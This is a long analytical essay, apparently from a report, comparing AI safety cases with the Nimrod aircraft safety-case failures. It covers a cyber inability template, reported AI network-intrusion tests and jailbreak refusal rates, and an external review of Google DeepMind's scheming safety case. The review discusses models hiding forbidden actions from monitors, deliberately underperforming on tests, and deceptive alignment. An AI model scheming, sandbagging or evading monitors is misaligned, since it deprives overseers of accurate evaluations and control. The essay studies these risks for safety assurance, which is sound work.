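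The defeaters in the template come from Robin Bloomfield and colleagues' work on safety arguments for autonomous vehicles, not from an accident report. Goemans and colleagues also take decomposition and substitution from a 2014 paper by Bloomfield and Netkachova, and they thank Bloomfield for feedback or input on their paper. They say that writing defeaters down shows how a safety case could fail and where a developer needs further safeguards. They do not present it as a treatment for confirmation bias.

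The template meets the definition of a structural change, since a safety case that follows it must contain objections as well as support. But the change did not come from the Nimrod accident, and the template does not address who writes the objections, a concern that Haddon-Cave's account might have suggested. The developer writes the defeaters as well as the claims. The template includes a defeater for commercial pressure biasing the choice of tasks (D5.1), but none for the possibility that the same pressure could lead a developer to choose objections it can answer. An outside reviewer who writes a counter-case has less reason to choose easy objections.

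A published list of objections may also discourage people from thinking of others. The Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises Kelly's warning about safety cases that become routine through reuse. He thought an organisation should worry when all the safety cases in a field begin to look alike, and that a reviewer should ask whether the writer has forced the issues into a previously accepted structure. A company that copied all eight defeaters would appear self-critical even if it had raised no new doubts about its own model.

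### A claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues object to the way the template supports C2.2, the claim about novel attacks. The template attaches the evidence directly to the claim, without an argument for why it is enough. They think this leaves out a core part of the notation, which is meant to help people explain and justify their claims.

The evidence is that the developer monitors how people use the model and what attackers in general are doing (E2.1), has a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change (E2.2), and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly (E2.3).

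The missing argument matters more for C2.2 than for the other claims to which the template attaches evidence directly. Those are mostly narrow, such as whether the testers followed good practice, while C2.2 covers every kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. The argument would be roughly that the developer will notice novel attacks, will respond to them, and will do so before they cause unacceptable harm, so the risk from them is acceptable. The third step is the doubtful one, and D2.1 disputes it. If the argument were in the tree, the developer would have to support that step with evidence about how fast attacks spread and how fast it can react, whereas it can leave a defeater unanswered.

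The missing argument would also show that C2.2 is a different kind of claim from the rest of the tree. The template is supposed to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards in case the model has that capability, and they provide no evidence about whether it does.

Kelly described a similar shortcut, and the Military Aviation Authority repeats the description. A writer claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cites the hazard log as evidence, when the real argument is less straightforward. The diagram looks complete, so readers are less inclined to question how people actually manage the hazards. A box that points to an emergency protocol can have the same effect.

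### A false entry in the tree

The Nimrod safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in a compartment that had neither. An invented example, not from Goemans and colleagues, can test whether their tree would expose such an error.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot help a non-expert attack a water company. Its records list exercises on the software that controls pumps and valves. In fact there are none. A contractor planned them, ran out of time and never corrected the list. All the finished exercises involve ordinary websites, and the model does badly on them. The developer records the water company hazard as tested and dealt with. A reviewer who works down the tree would find the following:

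1. **C3.x, the choice of risk models.** The attack on the water company is on the list, so nothing looks wrong.
2. **C4.1 and C4.2, the scores.** The model did score below the pass mark on the exercises that exist.
3. **C5.1, the choice of exercises.** This claim says that the exercises are a good guide to what the model could do against real infrastructure, and here it is false. The evidence for it is experiments and expert opinion. An expert who opens the exercises will see only websites, but one who reads the developer's list will probably approve it.
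4. **D5.1, biased choice of tasks.** Nobody chose the tasks dishonestly. Still, the outside validation that answers this objection could find the error, again only if the validators open the exercises.
5. **E7.1, independent review of the results.** The reviewers confirm that the scores are correct.
6. **C7.x, the effort to bring out the model's abilities.** The testers worked hard on the websites.

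C5.1 is therefore the claim most likely to expose the error, and including it in the tree is an improvement. A matching claim in the Nimrod safety case, that every listed safeguard was fitted and would work in that compartment, might have led someone to inspect the aircraft. But the claim only helps if the person checking it examines the exercises. An expert who signed off without looking, as QinetiQ did, would approve the false entry.

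If nobody finds the error before release, monitoring might reveal it later. However, the template asks for monitoring in support of C2.2, which deals with novel attacks. Breaking into a water company by a familiar method is a conventional attack, so this monitoring might miss it. A developer that monitored more widely would see the attack, but probably only after it had happened.

The tree does worse if the false entry is in the emergency protocol. For example, the protocol might state that the company can take the model offline within an hour, when in fact a business partner runs copies that the company cannot switch off. The protocol serves as the evidence required at E2.3 that the developer will respond effectively. D2.1 covers whether the response would be fast enough, and D2.2 covers whether the company would be willing to shut down a profitable product, but neither covers whether the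 shutdown would work. No box in the tree would expose this error, although a rehearsal would do so in an afternoon.

### Past releases as evidence

Goemans and colleagues remark that earlier releases of language models had not led to any novel attacks, and that whether future systems might do so "remains speculative". This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying. The argument from past releases is weaker in one way, because the Nimrod fleet was the same type of aircraft throughout, whereas each new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

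No claim in the tree depends on the remark, which is only a comment in the text, so a reviewer could delete it without changing the argument. By contrast, the Nimrod safety case gave past service a formal role. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it cited "in-service data" for its mistaken rating of fuel leaks as "improbable". In a speech to an oil industry conference, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s "did not ring alarm bells", so the record contained warnings that people had stopped noticing.

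Keeping the remark out of the tree protects only partly against the problem. The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway also made people less careful, and a belief that novel attacks are speculative could do the same to a developer. It may even have affected the template, which gives conventional attacks several levels of claims and novel attacks three pieces of evidence and two unanswered objections. Goemans and colleagues have another explanation for the difference, which is that nobody can design a test for an attack nobody can foresee. They also ask for monitoring despite the clean record, which is more caution than the Nimrod team showed.

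### The inability claim after December 2026

The template no longer applies to leading models, because it relies on their lacking a capability that they now have. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had analysed the likely threats, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

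Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The technical non-expert in the template has up to $1,000 and several weeks.

The test had three limits: the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A developer using the template cannot discount the result because the safeguards were off, since Goemans and colleagues define inability as lacking a capability "even absent any safeguards". The other two limits do leave some doubt about how the models would do against a well-defended power station. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets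 but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored only 52% on exercises in evading detection, about the same as its predecessor.

A developer might therefore still claim that its model cannot defeat the best-protected targets. But under the template, developers start with the easiest attacks and infer that harder ones are of little concern if the model fails at those. Once a model succeeds at the easier attacks, the developer can no longer rely on this inference and would have to test every harder case separately. Most organisations are also less well protected than those targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

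Novel attacks are also less speculative than they were. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without detailed human direction, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking such targets. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. A developer in that position cannot assert C2.2 as a claim about what its model is unable to do.

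None of this shows the template was wrong when it appeared. AISI wrote in 2024 that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, at least for severe risks such as loss of control, but that much more capable models might need other arguments. A developer can still use an inability argument for a weaker model.

For Astra, OpenAI relies on safeguards. It reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety case that used the 91.5% figure would need side-claims much like those in the template, beginning with the claim that the test requests resemble what real attackers will try. It would also have to account for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made eight attempts would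 have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so the developer would need evidence that it identifies people who keep trying before one of their requests works.

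## Outside review that tries to show the system is unsafe

In the invented water company example, the false entry is discovered only if an outside expert opens the exercises. The Nimrod project had outside experts from QinetiQ, but they did not read the reports, so the MOD learned nothing about the aircraft from their approval. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ also asked no intelligent questions at the main handover meetings and signed off the work contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

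Leveson advised giving people the opposite task of showing that the system is unsafe. Six outside reviewers tried this on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the MOD now asks of an auditor

Weak auditing predates the Nimrod case. In his 2017 lecture, Haddon-Cave quotes Major Holden, a former railway inspector who gave evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Holden complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He thought they might lack the skill, or might believe that nobody wanted more than a compliance check. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

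After the loss of XV230, the MOD reconsidered the role of independent safety reviewers. DE&S (2011), its equipment and support organisation, published model contract terms in *The Use of Independent Safety Auditors in DE&S*. The terms separate an adviser, who helps a team with its safety work, from an auditor, who judges the result. The auditor may give only general advice, because anyone who recommends a specific fix has an interest in its success. DE&S discourages the abbreviation "ISA" because it could stand for either role.

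The auditor works to written terms of reference, a requirement that DE&S calls a key finding of Haddon-Cave's. The auditor should preferably come from an organisation wholly separate from the contractor, and does some independent analysis as well as reading the contractor's. One task is to confirm that the safety measures in the hazard log exist as recorded, which on the Nimrod would have meant looking for the fire suppression system. Auditors also have a duty to raise serious concerns outside their agreed scope, but they cannot stop a project, so someone with authority still has to listen to them.

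### What the early AI proposals ask of reviewers

Buhl and colleagues divide the process into three stages. The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides what to do. One body may both review and decide. Separating writing from approval would prevent one fault of the Nimrod project, whose team wrote part of the safety case and also approved it. But the Nimrod project also had a separate reviewer, so separation alone is not enough, and what the reviewer does with the documents matters more.

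In 2024, AISI wanted counter-cases and capable red teams. It also wanted safety case writers to commit to details, such as whether a red team may keep refining its attacks, so that critics have specific claims to challenge. Google DeepMind's safety framework at the time included a level of protection called "safety case with red team validation".

A red team attacks the safeguards, while reviewers writing a counter-case look for faults in the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion. If the argument omits a route to harm, the model can be dangerous even if its safeguards survive every attack the red team makes.

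### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues (May 2025), presents Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case depends on stealth, which is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances.

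Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Simplified, the argument they examined runs like this:

- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it was misaligned.
  - To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
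    - Stealth: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and AI systems will be under oversight at least as strong.
    - Situational awareness: experts agree that it is necessary.
  - The model lacks at least one of the two.
    - Stealth: it does worse than people on a set of five tests.
    - Situational awareness: it fails a set of eleven tests.

The logic is valid. The first branch is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the second is that the model lacks at least one of them. Together they rule out severe harm, so a critic has to show that one of the branches is false or unsupported.

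The reviewers nevertheless objected to the "or", because guidance on Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) discourages arguments of this form. They wanted Google DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. This would give some protection if the first branch were wrong and one ability turned out to be enough, but less than it seems, because a model that deliberately did badly on the tests could spoil the evidence for both.

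### How the review worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, a development of CAE in which a case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, helped to create the method. Their work had seven steps:

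1. They studied safety cases and the method.
2. Each of them read the case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They checked its scope, its purpose, its logic and its use of CAE.
4. They drew a model of the system that the case was about.
5. They brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four in detail.
6. They weighed the test results, read the literature that the case cited and looked for counter-examples.
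7. They wrote three counter-cases.

One recommendation is that reviewers form their own view of the dangers before discussing them with colleagues or reading the developer's analysis, so that neither influences them. The worry is that a reviewer who follows the developer's reasoning will miss what the developer missed.

The third step immediately exposed problems. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

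In the fourth step, they described a system with eleven components, including the model's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. They say Google DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. Even a model that is poor at working out its situation could get the facts from its memory or an instruction.

The fifth step came closest to Leveson's advice. In two of the four routes to harm, present models could weaken Google DeepMind's defences in ways a later model could exploit. The other two led to harm directly, and one of these began with an employee's mistake, such as giving the model far more access than its task required. In the examples of this route that they worked out, the reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary. This is the kind of omitted hazard that Leveson worried about, because the danger would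 remain even if the model did badly on every test of these abilities. The top claim in Google DeepMind's paper is not limited to scheming, although the company could reply that scheming was the paper's subject.

The method's contribution is harder to judge. The reviewers admit that many of their later findings were already evident in the doubts they wrote down after the first reading, at least once they had pooled them. Those with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more. Two reviewers also tried a formal technique for weighing the evidence, and found trying it valuable but the results "not directly useful". A regulator with little time might therefore learn a good deal from a few experienced people who read a case separately and compare notes. The structured work did, however, turn the reviewers' doubts into specific objections that a developer could answer.

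The case is presented as an inability argument, but how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. The reviewers noticed this mixture of inability and control on their first reading and listed it among the points they might have developed with more time. It deserved more attention, because if the argument is partly about control, Google DeepMind needs evidence about the oversight as well as tests of the model.

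### What the tests supported

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave verdicts in words, because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Ability | Does the model lack it on these tests? | Does it lack the ability that matters in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Moderate support | Weak support |
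| Basic situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

"Weak support" means that the results would not be very surprising even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had these abilities, not that it probably had them.

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to take a forbidden action and hide the evidence, and in the other it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. A third test involved breaking rules as part of a long strategy, which a model might fail simply because it plans badly. A fourth measured whether models could influence people's decisions. They did so undetected in 35–56% of cases, which raises doubts about oversight.

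The reviewers judged that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three separate tests, because nine of them depended on the model noticing that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Most of the tests also lasted only a single session each, so they could not show what a model might learn about its surroundings over weeks of work.

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing its tests. They could judge whether a test measured the right thing, but their seven steps did not include running the tests, so they relied on the developer for the scores. For this reason, DE&S asks an auditor to attend trials and examine the trail of evidence.

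### Software accidents as counter-examples

The premise about human oversight was the easiest part of the argument to compare with history. Google DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as support. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or worked example in the paper, only a short paragraph in which Phuong and colleagues assert that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

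The reviewers answered with two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases one harmful change got through the ordinary controls, and this took no exceptional skill at concealment.

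However, both were mistakes, while the safety case is about a model that intends to do harm. How much this difference matters depends on what the premise covers. Taken literally, the premise covers every kind of severe harm that people might cause, so the CrowdStrike outage refutes it. The reviewers also understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately worded its top claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, accidents are a fair test of that assumption.

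The analogy is weaker if the premise covers only deliberate harm. A saboteur could submit the same faulty update with little stealth and call it a mistake. But the saboteur would need to know in advance which change would crash the computers, whereas the accidental one was a rare failure among many harmless updates. An engineer who makes an honest mistake also has no bad intentions for a colleague to notice. The accidents make it plausible that a scheming model could do serious damage without great stealth, but they do not show how likely that is.

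Knight Capital is also the poorer example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers mention a better case only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, well above the threshold, after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised bets from his supervisors. The reviewers class this with the other two cases as a failure of oversight that did not require top-level covert behaviour. That is debatable, since he deceived people whose job was to check on him. Still, if one trader could do this inside a bank, Google DeepMind needs to explain why nobody could do it inside a technology company.

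These cases show that Google DeepMind cannot take the premise for granted and needs evidence about its own controls, although none of them shows that oversight at Google would fail.

This is a more demanding use of accidents than in most of the earlier proposals. Buhl and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review to show that safety cases need capable reviewers, while Barrett and colleagues use accidents as evidence against one particular claim. A developer who accepted their objection would have to narrow the claim or support it better. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's book as the source of their adversarial approach, but do not cite Haddon-Cave.

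### Three counter-cases

The reviewers argue in their counter-cases that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They do not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

**The tests are not enough to support the conclusion.** The safety claim is about what the model is unable to do, but the tests only record what it does in particular tasks. The model might have done badly on purpose, and Google DeepMind did not rule this out or use any technique to prevent it. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically must be shown to have a probability of failure of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system only from the outside. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so reaching one in a billion would take about three billion trials.

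That last point would defeat almost any inability argument, including the one in the cyber template, so it is a criticism of the whole approach more than of Google DeepMind's tests. A developer might reply that one in a billion is the wrong target for a model in limited internal use, but would then have to choose and defend another, and Google DeepMind had not set a target.

**Nobody has shown that human oversight is good enough.** Google DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly anyone can intervene or who can switch it off. An AI system can work faster than its reviewers and produce more than they can read. Thousands of copies may share the same fault. Reviewers get tired, and they check less carefully as their trust in a system grows.

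This is the strongest of the three, because much of it builds on doubts that Google DeepMind had raised itself. Ten of the reviewers' twenty defeaters were already in the developer's paper. Phuong and colleagues had noted, for example, that overseers might watch AI systems less closely than they watch employees, and that a company might weaken its oversight to save money. They called such doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. They were much more open than BAE Systems, which concealed how many hazards it had left unresolved. But in both safety cases, the conclusion does not take account of the unresolved items.

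**The case covers only the product.** Aviation and nuclear regulators do not accept product tests alone, and the reviewers also wanted evidence about the company and its processes. They wanted this partly because developers keep updating a model after testing it, so results for one version may not apply to the next. CrowdStrike's outage similarly came from an update to a product already in use.

### What the review could not settle

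The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in the published paper rather than in the company's work. For example, Google DeepMind may have an unpublished hazard log or a detailed unpublished description of its oversight. The reviewers acknowledge that the engineering documents they expected to see may exist, but they had to judge the case without them.

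The reviewers were also unsure what the safety case was for. Google DeepMind cites it in its description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release, and they applied the standard they would expect if someone had. That standard was too severe if the case was only a research exercise. The reviewers also called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and wrote that its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

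Measured against the MOD's terms for auditors, the review was much better than QinetiQ's in some respects and no better placed in others:

| What DE&S asks for | QinetiQ on the Nimrod | The review of Google DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| A clear role | Never clarified | Clear to the reviewers, who set it themselves |
| Reading the evidence | Did not read BAE's reports | Read the published case closely, but had no internal records |
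| Independent analysis | Did not check BAE's work properly | Produced its own system model and routes to harm |
| Raising concerns | Signed off the work | Published its concerns |
| Effect on the decision | Approval helped the work to pass | No formal role |

The reviewers recommend changes that would deal with several of these weaknesses. They want developers to tell reviewers which decision a case supports, give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence, and let reviewers run tests themselves where possible. Most of the recommendations change the process, but two would change the argument by requiring a developer to state what would make the case invalid and to justify accepting the risk from each defeater left open.

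They also recommend listing the company, not individual employees, as the author of any safety case that supports a release, because people find harsh criticism hard to take. Haddon-Cave's reforms instead made named individuals personally responsible for risk. A company could do both by listing itself as the author and naming one executive who accepts the risk. Without that executive, everyone involved could assume that somebody else had checked.

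### Whether any review changed a document or a decision

The review of Google DeepMind's case came too late to affect the model's release. Phuong and colleagues published the case in May 2025 and expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months. The review appeared in April 2026. Barrett and colleagues report no change by Google DeepMind in response, either to the case or to its use of the model.

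An earlier start would have helped only partly. One round of review took three of the four months the case was meant to hold, and a proper exchange would take several rounds. The reviewers suggest that with a cooperative developer, they could have rejected the case within the first few weeks because its scope was unclear, and asked for the missing documents before spending time on the details, but this requires that the developer has to answer them.

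METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to this. Barrett and colleagues consider them the nearest comparison to their own work, though one difference they give is their own limited contact with the developer. METR published its review of the pilot report in October 2025 and its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026.

The pilot is the best evidence that review can have an effect, because work on it led Bowman and colleagues to revise their account of how a model might cause harm. But they did not separate METR's influence from that of Anthropic's internal reviewers or from the writers' own thinking. The pilot was also a rehearsal, so no reviewer could have used it to stop a release.

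Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). What the auditors are told to check will matter as much as their independence. If they only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, this will be the kind of audit Holden complained about. Even a thorough annual audit may come after a company has released several models, unless the auditors can examine the safety argument for each model before the company decides whether to release it.

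## Safety arguments written after the design is finished

A safety case can come too late to affect the design. The Nimrod's engineers began the aircraft's safety case more than thirty years after it entered service. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the result was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The standard remedy is a through-life safety case, which engineers begin during design and keep up to date.

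Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could end up with paper safety too. Their main criticism is that AI proposals mostly let a developer argue that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. They think the developer should also have to show that it built the model to be safe.

### Starting late and failing to update

Starting a safety case too late and neglecting it once it is written are faults that can occur separately, although the Nimrod safety case had both.

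A writer who starts after the design is finished can only defend the system or restrict its use. The Military Aviation Authority still saw this problem years after the Nimrod Review. Its audits found that people poorly understood how to develop a safety case, especially while the ministry was buying a new aircraft and bringing it into service. The measures later needed to manage the risks often limited what crews could do with the aircraft. In 2016, researchers commissioned by the authority recommended that safety requirements influence what the ministry buys and that the authority endorse projects at key milestones.

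People who start late may also be tempted to reconstruct the argument that the original designers should have made. McDermid and Kelly considered this "reverse engineering" counterproductive, and Haddon-Cave agreed. They wanted engineers working on an old aircraft to look for hazards, check the controls on them and identify the most urgent repairs. An AI company with no safety case for a model already in use could follow the same advice.

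The second fault arises because facts change. An argument that fuel couplings rarely leak might be sound when the couplings are new but wrong once they have aged. Writing the argument earlier does not solve this problem. Someone has to notice the change and have a reason to reopen the argument.

### Built to be safe, or only tested

Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover earlier decisions too. For example, a developer might remove material about weapons from the data used in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Managers might also consider, before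 development begins, whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because the effects of AI development choices are harder to predict. An engineer who chooses the thickness of a part can calculate the load it will bear, but a developer who removes weapons research from the training data has to test the model to find out what it still knows. Evidence about development is therefore often a test result. Feakins and colleagues give the example of "deliberative alignment", a training method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that this cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%.

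Evidence about how a model was developed can still help explain its test results. A model that does badly on questions about weapons may lack the knowledge or may be hiding it. If the developer removed the relevant material from the training data, lack of knowledge becomes the more likely explanation.

The criticism is strongest on timing. If tests at release reveal a danger, the company has already paid for the training run and will be reluctant to repeat it, whereas before training it would only have had to change a plan. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assessing risks across a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists details that companies could disclose about a training run, including who will evaluate the model and how many weeks or months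 the evaluators will have. A schedule that gave them only two weeks at the end would be an early sign that the safety case was being left until after the design was finished.

### Testing the charge on the proposals

The criticism that developers write safety arguments after finishing the design applies fairly well to the framework from Clymer and colleagues. They focus on deployment and say only that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. But they count internal use as deployment, including the use of a model to automate AI research, which may begin well before the model's public release. One of their sixteen example arguments also relies on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers who follow the framework can therefore use evidence about how they made the model, but they don't have to.

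"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" deals much better with updating the safety case. The case applies to a "deployment window", the period during which the system operates in a stated setting. Regulators would have to reassess the system before the developer could extend the window, much as they renew licences in other industries. During the window, auditors would monitor the system and revoke its certification if new evidence invalidated the safety case. Because users might find new ways around the safeguards, or a model that continues to learn might pick up dangerous knowledge, a developer who makes an inability argument must claim that the inability will last for the whole window.

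Revoking a certificate only helps if the company can withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues recognise that this kind of monitoring depends on keeping the model's weights secure. Once a company has published the weights, other people can train the model further, and no auditor can recall it.

Buhl and colleagues mention that developers in some industries write a safety case before they build the system and update it throughout its life. Their main example is deployment, but they add that a safety case could inform a decision to begin a training run. Their sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI model, pretrained with 10²⁶ computing operations, has expiry conditions. It allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software people build around models, and for further training with about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the pretraining amount. Once these allowances are used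 up, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The computing limit is easy to check because the company knows how much computing power it has used. Progress in prompting is harder to measure, and the company making the estimate is the one that would have to redo its safety case.

AISI considered training from the start. Its 2024 definition describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular "training or deployment context". The institute's later post on the work of Hilton and colleagues describes a safety case that evolves throughout development. In one example, engineers consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Hilton and colleagues discuss development, but find the detail minimal. They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because the steps of development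 affect one another and separate arguments could leave out those effects.

In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part. According to the Military Aviation Authority, this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context, whereas the uses of military aircraft vary widely. Frontier models have even more varied uses, which favours a single argument. But a company also needs some argument before it starts a training run, when there is no model to test. It could treat that early argument as the first report on one continuing safety case, so that the claims in it remain open to challenge after release.

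*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, is the proposal that deals most directly with updating, but it is not among the thirteen documents that Feakins and colleagues list. Cârlan and colleagues propose a system that helps developers revise a safety case semi-automatically, using a method from autonomous vehicles. The developer links claims to measurements called safety performance indicators, and a bad reading shows that a claim may no longer hold. They try this on a safety case template for cyberattacks.

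On the Nimrod, such an indicator would soon have shown that the leak rate given for the fuel couplings was false. But nobody had made a claim about fuel from the blow-off valve, so no indicator could have been tied to one. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first version of the argument has to be right.

They also say that developers in the older industries typically write a safety case before deployment and do not need to update it often, partly because revision is slow and expensive. Feakins and colleagues, by contrast, describe work on the safety case throughout a system's life as one of the defining features of the method. The official definitions support this view, but the Military Aviation Authority's audits suggest that practice has often fallen short. An AI developer who wants to copy the older industries should therefore rely more on their written standards than on their usual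 practice.

The criticism is right about what the AI proposals require before release, but it overstates how much they neglect what happens afterwards. Feakins and colleagues also say that the proposals are clearly not meant to produce documents that merely confirm safety, because their testing methods are rigorous.

### A tree with a branch for each stage

As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues offer a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Below it are two example hazards. One is that the model gives people information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. For each hazard, the developer has to show that it has sufficient controls at three stages:

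| Stage | Weapons information | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Filter the pretraining data; train the model to withhold what it has learned | Train the model to give a more faithful account of its reasoning; examine its internal workings for signs that it recognises tests |
| Deployment | Give the model written rules that make it harder to trick | Have another model oversee it |
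| After deployment | Monitor what it tells users | Monitor for reasoning that does not match its behaviour |

The main addition is the first row, where a developer who had done nothing about a hazard before release would have to leave a visible gap or invent an entry. The tree also has a place to state confidence that the list of hazards is complete, where a reviewer could object to an omission.

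Even so, the Nimrod team could have filled in a tree like this without leaving the office. It could have cited the insulation on the hot duct in the development branch and the maintenance records in the monitoring branch. In the operation branch, it could have cited the belief that the duct was hot only while engines started. The branches show which stage each control belongs to, but not when the claim was written or whether it influenced a decision, so an AI company could complete the development branch in the week before release.

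A dated record of something the safety case changed would be better evidence. For example, the developer might show that a hazard analysis before training led it to drop a set of data. Feakins and colleagues call risk management an iterative process, but no goal in their tree requires the developer to return to earlier stages. The tree could include a claim that a discovery at one stage makes the developer reconsider the others. On the Nimrod, each new piece of equipment near the hot duct should have prompted this kind of reconsideration.

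Their evidence is mostly placeholders, such as an "X% decrease" in harmful answers compared with earlier models. Placeholders are normal in a template, but even with a real number, a decrease would not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If harmful answers become ten times rarer and people use the new model ten times as much, the number of harmful answers stays the same.

Haddon-Cave extended his warning about self-fulfilling prophecies to GSN because a GSN tree starts from its conclusion. The lower goals in the new tree follow McDermid and Kelly's advice to argue that risks are under control, but the wording of the top goal does not.

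The tree would therefore help a conscientious developer notice missing work, but it would do little to stop one who only wanted a finished document.

### Whether one compelling case ends testing

Feakins and colleagues also disagree with a 2025 paper by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test models both with and without safeguards, and they think safety cases are insufficient for this purpose. They read a 1997 MOD standard to mean that "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", so "testing can stop" once a company has shown that the model is safe in one of the two conditions.

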